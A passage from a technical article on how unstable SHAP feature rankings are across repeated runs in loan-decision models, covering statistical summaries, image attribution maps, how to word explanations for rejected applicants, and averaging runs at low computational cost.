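| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

The table shows that the order is unreliable, but its median and range columns can mislead. The median can hide large effects. For existing credit lines, it equals the lowest score even though one run gave 0.084, so the mean must lie between 0.020 and 0.036. The mean is the better estimate of the target. The range depends on the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the range is about 60% wider on average with 20 runs than with five, so an analyst who does more runs would seem to have less stable results.

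Hwang and colleagues call a feature part of the stable core if it ranks in the top three in at least four of five runs, and stress that this cut-off is only illustrative. It is also unreliable with so few runs, because a feature that makes the top three in 60% of runs would pass about a third of the time.

An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists other summaries of repeated runs, including the share of identical explanations and the variance of each feature's weight. Sampling rarely produces identical scores, so the share of identical explanations is more useful for lists of top features. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a result stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. This threshold would be strict for lists of five features. Two lists that share four features have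 an index of 0.67, so more than 40% of pairs would have to match completely.

For images, the analyst can print a map of standard errors next to the map of scores, with the same colour scale. If the program instead stretches each map's colours to fill the scale, a map of pure noise can look as vivid as a real result. Fading out every pixel whose 95% interval includes zero helps, but even if no pixel in a 224 by 224 image had any effect, about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels would have intervals that exclude zero. These false positives may form convincing patches, because neighbouring pixels often share the same draws.

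### What the affected person needs

A rejected applicant needs to know which factors counted against the application and which of them are worth questioning. Plots may not be the best way to convey this. In the expert focus study *The explanation dialogues* (2025), some participants found SHAP plots confusing, one called them "too difficult for me", and another preferred written text. Some thought the plots could still help customers contest a decision by showing them where to ask further questions. If the ranking of factors is unstable, customers can end up asking about the wrong one.

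A short text for the loan applicant could read, "Your savings, checking account, credit amount and credit history all counted against your application. We cannot reliably say which counted most." This wording leaves out draws and standard errors without overstating how certain the order is. Hwang and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to explain such variation to non-experts, so a provider should test the wording on real readers. The provider should also avoid implying that improving one of these factors would have led to approval, because attribution scores do not establish that.

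One reason to show a single explanation is that several conflicting lists would burden an applicant with a problem that the provider should solve. Another is that repeated runs multiply the computation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions once, so five runs would take about five days.

When only one explanation is shown, it can be the average of several runs, with a mark beside any feature whose rank is uncertain. The marks should reflect the precision of the average, not how much the ranks change between single runs. The extra runs take little time for one applicant, since 24 hours for 9,000 predictions is roughly ten seconds each.

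Averaging may require no extra computation. Instead of running SHAP once with 100 background rows, the provider can split the same rows into five runs of 20. If every run covers all coalitions, the number of model evaluations and the average score stay the same. The provider also gets five scores for each feature, which it can use to calculate a standard error and decide which features to mark.
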